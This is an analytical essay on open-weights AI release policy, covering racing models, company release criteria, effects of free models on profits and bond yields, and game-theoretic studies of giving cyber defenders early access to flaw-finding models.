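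Anthropic has never released the weights of its Claude models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Danger can't fully explain Anthropic's policy, because the company also withholds old Claude models that current open models surpass. Other possible reasons are lost revenue and the risk that old weights could reveal methods Anthropic still uses.

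### What would change a policy

Each row in the worked example's table changes only one variable, so it can show how that variable shifts the release date.

| Variable | Change | When the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original example | Fifth period |
| Lead over free rivals | Closed profit falls by 3 a period instead of 2 | Fourth period |
| Complementary revenue | Publishing earns 7 a period instead of 3 | Third period |
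| Liability | Publishing brings an expected one-off loss of 15 | Sixth period |
| Liability | The expected loss is above 30 | Never |
| Dangerous capability | The company waits until a free model is equally capable | Sixth period |
| Training cost | The model costs 40 to train | Fifth period, if the company trains it at all |

Unlike the other variables, training cost doesn't affect the release date, because the company has already spent the money by then. It does affect whether the company trains the model at all. Training costs 40, and the model is worth 44.7 if the company can sell access first but only 30 if it has to publish immediately, so a company that had to publish immediately wouldn't train it. Habibi finds a related effect, in which only large companies keep developing new models once good free ones exist.

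Liability affects the timing of release only if it falls on the company and results from publishing the weights. A legal exemption for open models would reduce this liability and bring the release forward. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, delaying an expected loss of 15 by one period saves the company 10% of it, or 1.5. The company therefore publishes when its profit from keeping the weights closed falls to 1.5, instead of 3.

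Several companies have begun to consider dangerous capabilities when deciding whether to release weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met its release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark*. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve such criteria and review whether releases meet them, Axios reports.

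DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 goes further and ties publication to what other companies have released. Inc. Russia describes three levels, which DeepSeek applies separately to areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons:

- DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the best open models after its standard checks.
- If a model equals or surpasses the best open models but trails the best closed ones, DeepSeek requires a further risk assessment and the approval of its ethics committee. It may release such a model in stages.
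- If a model equals or surpasses the best closed models in any dangerous area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety. Otherwise it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit the model's abilities.

DeepSeek assesses website and API access separately from the release of weights, so it could sell access to a model while keeping its weights private. It hasn't yet withheld any model's weights under this policy.

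Under DeepSeek's policy, as in Habibi's model, a larger lead over free rivals makes publication harder. DeepSeek's stated reason is safety, while Habibi's company cares only about profit. If DeepSeek withholds a leading model, outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether it did so for safety or for profit.

The levels also move as other companies publish. If Moonshot releases a stronger model, an unreleased DeepSeek model can drop from the second level to the first even though its capabilities haven't changed. If every developer adopted the same rule, each would find it easier to publish second than first.

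## Do open weights speed up a race or slow it down?

A published model helps other developers catch up with the leader, and the closer race could push developers to go faster. It also competes with the models that companies sell, which makes winning worth less and could lead some developers to slow down or drop out.

### The older worry about openness

The concern that shared knowledge makes a race more dangerous is older than today's language models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can gain speed by reducing safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

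A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

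| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader lowers its safety until the second team no longer wants to undercut it. The leader's safety is then Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability. With e = 1, the risk of disaster is 20% for a lead of 0.8 and 70% for a lead of 0.3.

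Information in this model concerns who is ahead, and the teams never share code or weights. But a release that lets the second team catch up would reduce Δ, and with it the leader's safety margin. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that sharing can build trust and so reduce enmity. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.6, instead of 0.3 at e = 1. A release could therefore make this race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it does more to reduce the lead or the enmity.

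Four years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considered developers that publish their source code and research ideas as soon as they can. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier. Suppose making an AI safe takes six more months after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a one-month lead can't. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

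A larger group of developers is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without safeguards. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

Open weights give rivals less than the openness Bostrom describes would. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recalls that in 2016, critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a frontier developer. Today, the essay argues, people can use an open model but not improve on it. That goes slightly too far, since Cursor built its coding model partly on Kimi K2.5. But training the next frontier model takes computing power and methods that don't come with the weights.

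Some experimental evidence also suggests that a closer race may not always be more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, those who fell behind turned to unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a release that helps followers catch up could make them more careful, but it could also leave the leader less time to pause. This evidence is only suggestive, because players in an experiment have much less at stake than a company does.

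### What a racing lab gains from a month

Gan quantifies the pressure to race by modeling three labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research as it races to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the top of Gan's capability scale. A lab that goes faster finishes sooner but leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to control the more capable models. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

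A lab's payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs. The second discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r until the lab finishes in month T. In the last factor, B is what a surviving lab is worth in any case, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

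In Gan's baseline, r is 0.25% a month and the prize is worth 3B. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, which is about 1.08 at Gan's κ of 0.075.

Suppose the three labs are level, so that each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 2B if there is no catastrophe. One of them now considers slowing down enough to finish a month later. This would cost it two things:

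- Discounting takes 0.25% of its payoff.
- Its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. With a prize of 3B, that costs it 0.05B, which is 2.5% of its expected payoff.

The lab therefore loses 2.75% by waiting the month, but a catastrophe becomes less likely. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if all three labs take one more month. If only one lab slows down, the hazard falls by V/3. The lab accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%. Gan rounds this racing hurdle to 8.3% a month.

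If a common rule slowed all three labs by a month, the hazard would fall by the full V and nobody's odds of winning would change. Each lab would lose only the 0.25% from discounting, so the labs as a group would accept any delay with a V above 0.25%. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high, and it has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Calculation | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
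| Harm to the other two labs, which a lab doesn't count | 2r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ × 2 × 0.5 | 7.50 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

The 0.5 in the third row is the prize's share of the three labs' combined value. For N labs and a prize share of π, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A V of 8.25% means that a month's delay by all three labs would lower cumulative hazard by 0.0825. If the probability of catastrophe were 75%, the delay would reduce it to about 73%. A racing lab would not slow down for any smaller benefit.

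### How fast the labs go

In the baseline, an extra month is worth less when research is already slow. The labs therefore slow down until V has fallen to their hurdle, and a lower hurdle means a slower race. Gan's calculations give these results:

| Scenario | Computing power spent on research | Time to the finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
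| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule's pace achieves much less if only one lab adopts it. That lab's two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%. More safety research doesn't stop the race either. If every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

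These results aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also didn't measure how much a head start helps a company win customers. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to match. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore the part of the hurdle that discounting and uncounted harm can't explain. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month, and the contest accounts for about 1 point of it.

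The share of risk attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest is removed first. Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap. Making each lab count all the hazard from its own research first lowers the risk to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the gap attributable to the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab loses 2.5% per month of delay because of the contest, and this accounts for 7.5 points of the hurdle because the lab counts only a third of the benefit.

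### Why complete publication would slow the labs

If the labs publish every capability finding immediately, they share one frontier, which advances with their average research. Suppose the same lab as before cuts its research by the amount that would have delayed it by a month when it worked alone.

1. Because it supplies only a third of the research, all three labs finish a third of a month later.
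2. Its rivals are delayed as much as it is, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three. The 2.5% cost of falling behind disappears.
3. Discounting costs it a third of 0.25%, or about 0.08%.
4. The hazard falls by V/3, as it did before.

The lab now slows down if V/3 is more than 0.08%, so V must be above 0.25%, the same threshold as under the common rule. When the labs kept their findings secret, the lab bore the full disadvantage of a month's delay for a third of the safety benefit. Sharing findings cuts that disadvantage to a third and leaves the lab's benefit the same.

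Publication therefore removes both the contest and the uncounted harm. If only the contest disappeared, the labs would spend 0.33% of their computing power on research, but with complete publication they spend an average of 0.06%. The labs don't have to make or enforce an agreement about speed, though each must keep publishing everything.

Bostrom and Gan both expect openness to make developers more equal, but they draw opposite conclusions. In Bostrom's race, a developer can still get slightly ahead, so a small gain in speed may decide who wins, whereas nobody can get ahead in Gan's ideal case.

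Gan's formulas give some support to Bostrom's worry about races between those extremes. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of two level rivals, which gives it a 55% chance of winning the prize. A month's delay would then worsen a lab's odds enough to reduce its expected payoff by about 2.1% for the leader and 2.3% for each rival. If a release brings all three level but leaves them free to pull ahead again, the loss rises to 2.5% for each, so all three have slightly more reason to hurry than before.

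### How open weights fall short of the ideal

Publishing weights alone falls short of complete publication, because rivals still have to work out how to build the next model.

Open models also lag behind the best closed ones, recently by about four months. With κ at 0.075, a four-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Against two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning rises from 33% to 40%. A two-week head start would multiply its odds by only 1.04.

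Gan accepts that a delay in publication would restore part of the contest, and a simple extension of his model suggests that this part could be large. If labs publish their findings after four months, a lab that is one month ahead finishes before its rivals can read about its latest work. A one-month lead is therefore worth as much as it was under complete secrecy. Rivals' publications do limit how far a slow lab can fall behind. A lab that stopped its own research would end up four months behind, with a 27% chance of the prize. Late publication therefore reduces how much a lab loses by dropping out of the race, but not how much it loses by slowing down by a few weeks.

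The multiplier of 1.35 is only as reliable as the value of κ. In the calibration with a 25% probability of catastrophe, κ is about 0.01, and the same four-month head start multiplies the odds by 1.04. The market advantage shouldn't depend on how dangerous AI is, but it does here because κ also includes whatever else makes labs race. Estimating κ would therefore take evidence on how customers respond to a head start.

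Gan also leaves out foreign developers. If one of them reads everything the three labs publish and keeps its own findings secret, it can pull ahead, which gives the three labs a reason to speed up again. Sharing only among domestic labs would avoid this, but published weights are available everywhere.

Finally, sharing can slow a race only if slower development is safer. In Gan's model, a month's delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but it also adds a month of exposure to existing models. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only increase the danger, and labs would have no reason to slow down even if they shared everything.

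### What rivals can see

Openness can also affect a race by showing developers what their rivals have. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when at least one firm's capability exceeds the threshold.

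The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Racing brings higher profits at first. If progress by both firms raises their profits at a rate a, then two firms at the threshold are better off pacing when

hazard from racing ≥ (1 − g) × a

The hazard here is an average rate that summarises the risk of racing forever. With invented numbers, if profits grow by 10% a year at full speed and the threshold advances half as fast, pacing is better when the hazard is at least 5% a year. But Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of hazards in which racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms that would prefer to pace can still end up racing.

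A firm holds back more readily if it can see that its rival is holding back too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding each firm's internal capabilities for a fixed time lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. But in the 2013 model, teams that knew more about each other took more risks. Those teams chose their level of safety once and couldn't react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when a rival does.

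Published weights can reveal a developer's capabilities, but only those of the model it publishes. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 and kept a newer version for its own service, rivals could examine only the older one. A developer could also reveal its capabilities without publishing anything useful to competitors, for example by letting outsiders test its internal models.

### What a free model does to profits

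Bostrom noted that openness might also slow research, because companies earn less from ideas that everyone can use. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024) applies this reasoning to open weights and argues that customers who can use a free model will pay a closed developer only for its model's advantage over the free one.

Let f(y) be what customers would pay for a closed model that cost y to train if there were no alternative. If the best free model cost x to train, they will pay only f(y) − f(x), so a better free model reduces the closed developer's revenue. But the extra revenue from spending z on training instead of y is f(z) − f(y), which doesn't depend on x.

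Suppose f(y) = 20√y, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The table shows the developer's profit without a free model and with one that cost 25 to train. Customers value the free model at 20 × √25 = 100.

| Training cost | What customers would pay without a free model | Profit without a free model | Profit with a free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 160 | 96 | −4 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 144 | 240 | 96 | −4 |

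The free model takes away all the profit, but the best amount to spend is still 100. If the free model had cost 36 to train, even spending 100 would lose 20, and a company that cared only about profit would stay out of the market. Free models can therefore reduce the number of competitors without making the remaining ones spend less.

The conclusion is similar for a developer that already has a model and is considering a better one. Suppose customers value the old model at 200 and the new one at 300. If they value the free model at 100, the new model raises the developer's revenue from 100 to 200. If they value the free model at 200, revenue rises from 0 to 100. The gain is 100 in both cases, although the developer may feel much more threatened in the second. The gain shrinks only when customers value the free model more than the old one. If they value the free model at 240, the old model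 earns nothing and the new one earns 60, so the gain is 60.

This argument assumes a single closed developer and leaves out what that developer can learn from the free model, an omission that jessicata acknowledges. If the release also reveals methods that make each dollar of training twice as effective, the best amount to spend in the example rises from 100 to 200, and the profit returns to 100 even though customers can still use the free model. Weights alone would probably reveal much less, but the example shows that a release can raise spending if rivals learn enough from it.

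Gan's model suggests that open weights could greatly change both the length of the race and the risk of catastrophe if they change the number of labs competing. If one of his three labs gave up, the race would take 28 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53%. If a release instead allowed a fourth lab to join, the race would take 15 months and the probability would rise to 81%. A free AI model could have either effect, since it lowers the profit from competing but also makes it easier to catch up.

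The two models give different results for the labs that stay. In jessicata's model, a developer spends as much as before because the free model doesn't change what an improvement is worth. In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize and slow down when it is smaller. When he reduces the prize from half of the labs' total value to a quarter and keeps κ the same, they cut research from 50% to 8% of their computing power. Whether free models slow the remaining companies therefore depends on whether they mainly want to sell a better product or to win a dominant position.

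### States, prestige and other motives

Several readers of jessicata's post replied that profit isn't the only reason to race. One argued that open models could weaken companies' incentive to race while strengthening states' incentive. A government that considers itself hopelessly behind may decide not to invest in advanced AI. If its researchers then come close to the frontier by studying an open model, it may decide the race is worth joining. Lower prices would hardly discourage it, because it wants security or power.

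The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes nearly the opposite argument about states. If a country can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner doesn't keep its advantage for long. Winning is then worth less and losing does less damage, so both sides have less reason to race. The same reasoning applies to weights that the winner publishes, but it applies poorly to a state that believes a lead of a few weeks would be decisive.

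Both arguments could be right, but about different countries. A release may lead a state that had given up on competing to join the race, and may reassure one that was racing mainly out of fear of being left behind. Neither post gives evidence of how governments have responded to releases.

Another reader replied with an example about prestige. Suppose Alice has the best open model and wants AI progress to slow down, but also wants to keep her lead. When Bob releases a better open model, Alice publishes her next one sooner than planned. The free model's effect on prices is irrelevant because neither sells access. This could describe developers that use open releases to attract researchers and attention.

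Companies with mixed motives can also react differently from jessicata's profit-maximiser. A developer that would rather not advance the frontier might hold back while its current model earns enough, then train a much stronger one when a free rival threatens its income. If free models became good enough, the developer would go bankrupt and stop building models.

Founders' optimism could also delay the effect on entry. Another reader pointed out that people who start AI companies tend to be unusually confident of success, so falling profits might take years to discourage them. In the meantime, they would try to stay ahead of the free models.

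### What bond prices can show

Investors' reactions to model releases give some indirect evidence of what they expect from open and closed AI. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined yields on US government bonds (the annual return from holding them) around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Developers published the weights in 23 of these releases and kept them private in the other 24. He tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together.

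Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference of 0.27 to 0.30 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and in some of his checks Björkegren couldn't distinguish it from the general trend. When he combined all the releases, the fall and the rise roughly cancelled out.

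Open and closed models differ in other ways, so he also divided the releases by the models' performance, their distance from the frontier and their effect on forecasts of when general AI will arrive. None of these explained the pattern. Among open models, whether the developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference.

Even so, the direction of the change in yields is hard to interpret. In one economic theory, people save less if they expect either enormous wealth or the end of humanity, which raises long-term interest rates. Higher yields after open releases could therefore reflect either expectation. They could also mean that investors expect many more companies to borrow money for their own AI systems, which open weights make possible.

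Part of the movement comes from inflation. For inflation-protected bonds, the difference between open and closed releases shrinks to 0.15–0.18 points. The theory about wealth and extinction concerns real interest rates, so at most this smaller difference can count as evidence for it.

Björkegren's results don't show whether developers race harder after an open release. The regression measures the effect of releases only if their timing is unrelated to other news that moves bond markets. Some of the bond-market movement began about seven trading days before release, which could be due to leaks or to something unrelated to AI.

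Share prices bear more directly on jessicata's argument, because a free model should reduce what investors expect closed developers to earn. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. But many of these differences could have been due to chance, and when Björkegren included all the releases, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open ones.

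## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a dangerous model is meant to delay attackers and give defenders time to prepare, but Commey shows how it can delay defenders more than attackers if well-funded attackers find a substitute first.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people affected into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes and strip the safeguards from open weights.
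- Opportunistic attackers don't go looking for substitutes. There are more of them when access is cheap and easy.
- Dispersed defenders are the many independent people and organisations that maintain and protect software. An extra maintainer may cover a program or a country that nobody covered before, so wide participation adds protection of its own.

A social planner chooses among four policies, to which Commey's baseline gives these values:

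| Policy | Defenders' reach | Opportunistic misuse, per year | Other benefits, per year | One-off loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Defender-first window, before publication | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Reach measures how widely defenders can take part, from 0 to 1. The other columns are in arbitrary units of welfare. "Other benefits" include privacy, competition and local control. The one-off loss represents lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall. When a defender-first window ends, the values for safeguarded open weights apply. All of Commey's baseline numbers are illustrative assumptions.

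The harm that sophisticated adversaries do depends on the gap between their capability and the defenders':

gap = 0.05 + 1.10 × S − (0.95 + 0.55 × reach) × D

S is 1 if adversaries have the capability and 0 if they don't, and D is the same for defenders. Under controlled access, the gap is 1.15 and harm is 1.24 a year when only adversaries have the capability, compared with a gap of about 0.10 and harm of 0.49 a year when both groups do. Harm rises faster as the gap widens. Safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but also hinder legitimate work, which reduces the defenders' term by 13%.

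The planner adds everything up over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × (other benefits − harm from the gap − opportunistic misuse) dt − one-off loss

The discount rate ρ is 0.35, so a benefit a year from now counts for about 70% of one today.

### How much a release adds for each group

A group's substitution rate is the sum of the rates for all its routes to a substitute. Commey counts access bought through intermediaries as one of these routes. His baseline total is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. He doesn't split these totals by route, but they could arise if, for example, rivals' releases supplied both groups at 0.70 a year and theft supplied only adversaries, at 0.25. Preventing all theft would then lengthen the adversaries' average wait from 1.05 years to 1.43, the same as the defenders'.

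The share of a group still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is its substitution rate. A release gives the capability to everyone in that share, so it adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group. With the baseline rates, the numbers after one year are:

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds the model | 61% | 50% |
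| Chance of access if it releases the model | 100% | 100% |
| Increase due to release | 39 points | 50 points |

Defenders gain more access than adversaries because fewer of them would have had it anyway. They also gain more on Commey's second measure, discounted time with the capability. Restriction reduces a group's access by 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years, which is 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders.

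In the baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95), so who gains more from release depends on the planner's time horizon. Three months after the decision, release has added 0.87 units of capability to adversaries and 0.80 to defenders. After a year, it has added 0.43 and 0.47. The order switches at about seven months, so two officials who agree on every rate can still disagree about who gains more if one is concerned with the next few months and the other with the next five years.

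The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In Commey's example, adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both. After a year, release raises adversaries' access by 82 points and defenders' by 22, so it helps adversaries 3.7 times as much. This could describe a market in which any legitimate company can buy access to several closed models and adversaries can't pass the identity checks. A large bank may have that kind of access, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not, so the result can depend on whom the analyst counts as a defender.

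Release can also add more to adversaries' capability than to defenders' even when adversaries find substitutes faster. This can happen, for example, if they find substitutes four times as fast but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

None of these comparisons includes opportunistic attackers. They have almost no chance of getting a substitute, so a release gives them nearly the full capability. Even if defenders gain more from a release than sophisticated adversaries do, a planner still has to weigh the defenders' gain against the gains of both kinds of attacker.

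### The point at which release beats control

Faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for release in Commey's model, because control then prevents less of their harm. To find the rate at which release overtakes control, he uses a simpler version in which harm is proportional to capability. A unit of adversary capability causes harm α, and a unit of defender capability prevents harm β. The advantage of release over control is

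Ψ(λ) = Ψ(0) + (αq/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

Here λ and q are the adversaries' values. Ψ(0) is the advantage that release would have if adversaries never found a substitute, and it is usually negative. The second term starts at zero and approaches αq/ρ as substitution gets faster. The two terms cancel at the threshold

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −ρΨ(0)/(αq)

Commey doesn't assign values to α and β. If both are 1 and every other input is at its baseline, θ is 0.53 for safeguarded open weights and the threshold is 0.39 a year, so release beats control if adversaries wait less than 2.6 years on average. In the baseline they wait about one year. The next table changes one input at a time.

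| Change | Threshold, per year | Better policy at the baseline rate of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | Release |
| Opportunistic misuse doubles | 0.89 | Release |
| Adversary capability does twice as much harm | 1.13 | Control |
| Wider participation adds no protection | 3.2 | Control |
| Opportunistic misuse quadruples | None | Control |
| Release's lead in other benefits quadruples | None | Release |

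The last two rows have no threshold. When opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control is better even if sophisticated adversaries get a substitute immediately, because it still keeps the model from everyone else. When the other benefits of openness are large enough, release is better even if adversaries would never have found a substitute.

In the fourth row, the extra maintainers and small organisations add nothing beyond what each unit of access provides, so release is the better policy only if adversaries would find a substitute in less than four months on average. That adversaries would quickly find a substitute is therefore a weak argument for release on its own, and supporters of release also need evidence that these newcomers protect something.

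The case for release is much stronger when the adversary already has a substitute for the model. Control then leaves that adversary's capability unchanged and keeps tools from defenders, though it still limits opportunistic misuse. In Commey's full model at the baseline, safeguarded release produces 0.35 more units of welfare than control. The difference grows to 0.84 if adversaries have the capability from the start.

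### Giving defenders a head start

Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone else gets the weights later. This gives the defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders complete deployment, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that a defender finishes at about time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

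P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the baseline μ is 2.5, which means an average of almost five months for deployment. A one-year window then succeeds with a probability of about 70%. In Commey's unfavourable case, defenders take two years on average and adversaries find a substitute in three months, and the chance is 11%. The combinations in between show how much each side's speed matters:

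| Chance of success in a one-year window | Adversaries' rate 0.95 | Adversaries' rate 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| Deployment rate 0.5 | 26% | 11% |

Extending the window beyond six months helps little. In the baseline, the defender has a 60% chance of finishing in time with a six-month window, 70% with a year, and only 72% with no limit, because after a year the defender has usually either finished or lost to the adversary. In the unfavourable case, even an unlimited window gives at most a one-in-nine chance. If somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, as happened with Stable Diffusion, the window would end early and the baseline chance would fall to 8%.

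A defence should count as "deployed" only when it is working, which is harder to observe than whether defenders have access to the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a real defender-first programme, gave selected US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, although the weights stayed private. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, could measure how quickly the companies fixed reported flaws but not whether users installed the patches.

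### The older problem of software flaws

Security researchers have long faced a similar choice about individual software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes it later, by convention after 90 days. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner who sets the delay before publication and a vendor who decides how fast to write a patch. In their model, the best delay lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, because the vendor needs time to write the patch but has less reason to hurry without a deadline.

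Commey's formula leaves out that second effect, because μ stays the same however long the window is. Suppose a six-month deadline led defenders to work at a rate of 4 instead of 2.5. They would succeed with a probability of 74%, compared with 70% for a full year at the slower rate. A developer that extends the window whenever its partners fall behind could therefore end up with less protection.

Canann (2019) finds in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for unknown flaws. Commey's threshold follows the same logic, since secrecy protects little if attackers will soon find what is being withheld.

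Comparing a model to a software flaw has limits, because knowledge of a flaw is nearly worthless to attackers once users have installed the patch, while a published model can go on finding flaws in new software for years. A head start for defenders protects whatever they fix before the model is published, and after that attackers and defenders search with the same model.

### A race between patches and exploits

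AI makes flaws easier to find, so keeping any single flaw secret protects users for less time. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) therefore study giving defenders early access to the model that finds flaws, rather than early notice of each flaw. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice first and the others respond. A developer decides how many weeks a defender will have its new model before an adversary gets it, and can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both.

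The two sides then race over each flaw. The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it). The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Each step before shipping has a set chance of success per week, which is higher with the newer model. The adversary can also study a shipped patch to work out what it fixes.

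Landolt and colleagues applied the game to the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so their estimates give these totals for a single flaw, leaving aside the route through shipped patches:

| Policy | Adversary has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Release to both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender first | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
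| Withhold from both | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

Only the defender-first policy lets the defender finish before the adversary on average. Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the defender still has more steps to complete. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changes. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from a lead over the adversary, but hardly at all from greater capability on both sides.

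With two flaws to fix and the chosen penalty for delay, the best defender-first window is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. When the capability estimates were redrawn 150 times for each of four successive steps between models, a defender-first window was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

Those percentages should be read with caution because the weekly chances behind them are estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made from test results while playing five invented security experts. The draws reflect disagreement among the five but not any error they shared. The developer in the game also counts the defender's welfare in its own payoff. A developer that cared only about the cost of delay would release to both sides immediately.

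The biggest difference from Commey's model is that Landolt and colleagues' adversary keeps the older model until the developer releases the new one, and can't steal the new model or use a rival's. At Commey's baseline rate, an adversary would have a 65% chance of still lacking a substitute after 168 days (five and a half months), but at a rate of 4 a year, the chance would be only 16%. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so the adversary might well catch up within the 168 days through somebody else's release. Landolt and colleagues explain convincingly why a lead helps the defender, but they assume that the developer can guarantee one.

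Their policies also don't distinguish between publishing weights and opening an API to the public. Public API access would end the defender's lead too, but the developer could revoke that access.

### What happened during GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known attempt to use time in this way. It announced the model in February 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI used the delay to give four research institutions early access to study misuse, bias, the detection of machine-written text and people's susceptibility to disinformation. It also watched online forums for signs that anyone was planning to misuse the model.

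OpenAI divided potential attackers into three tiers, from curious people with few skills to well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. On the forums, it saw some less skilled people discuss misuse, but they showed little ability to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by May. OpenAI could not observe the most skilled groups through forums, and those groups were the most likely to have other options.

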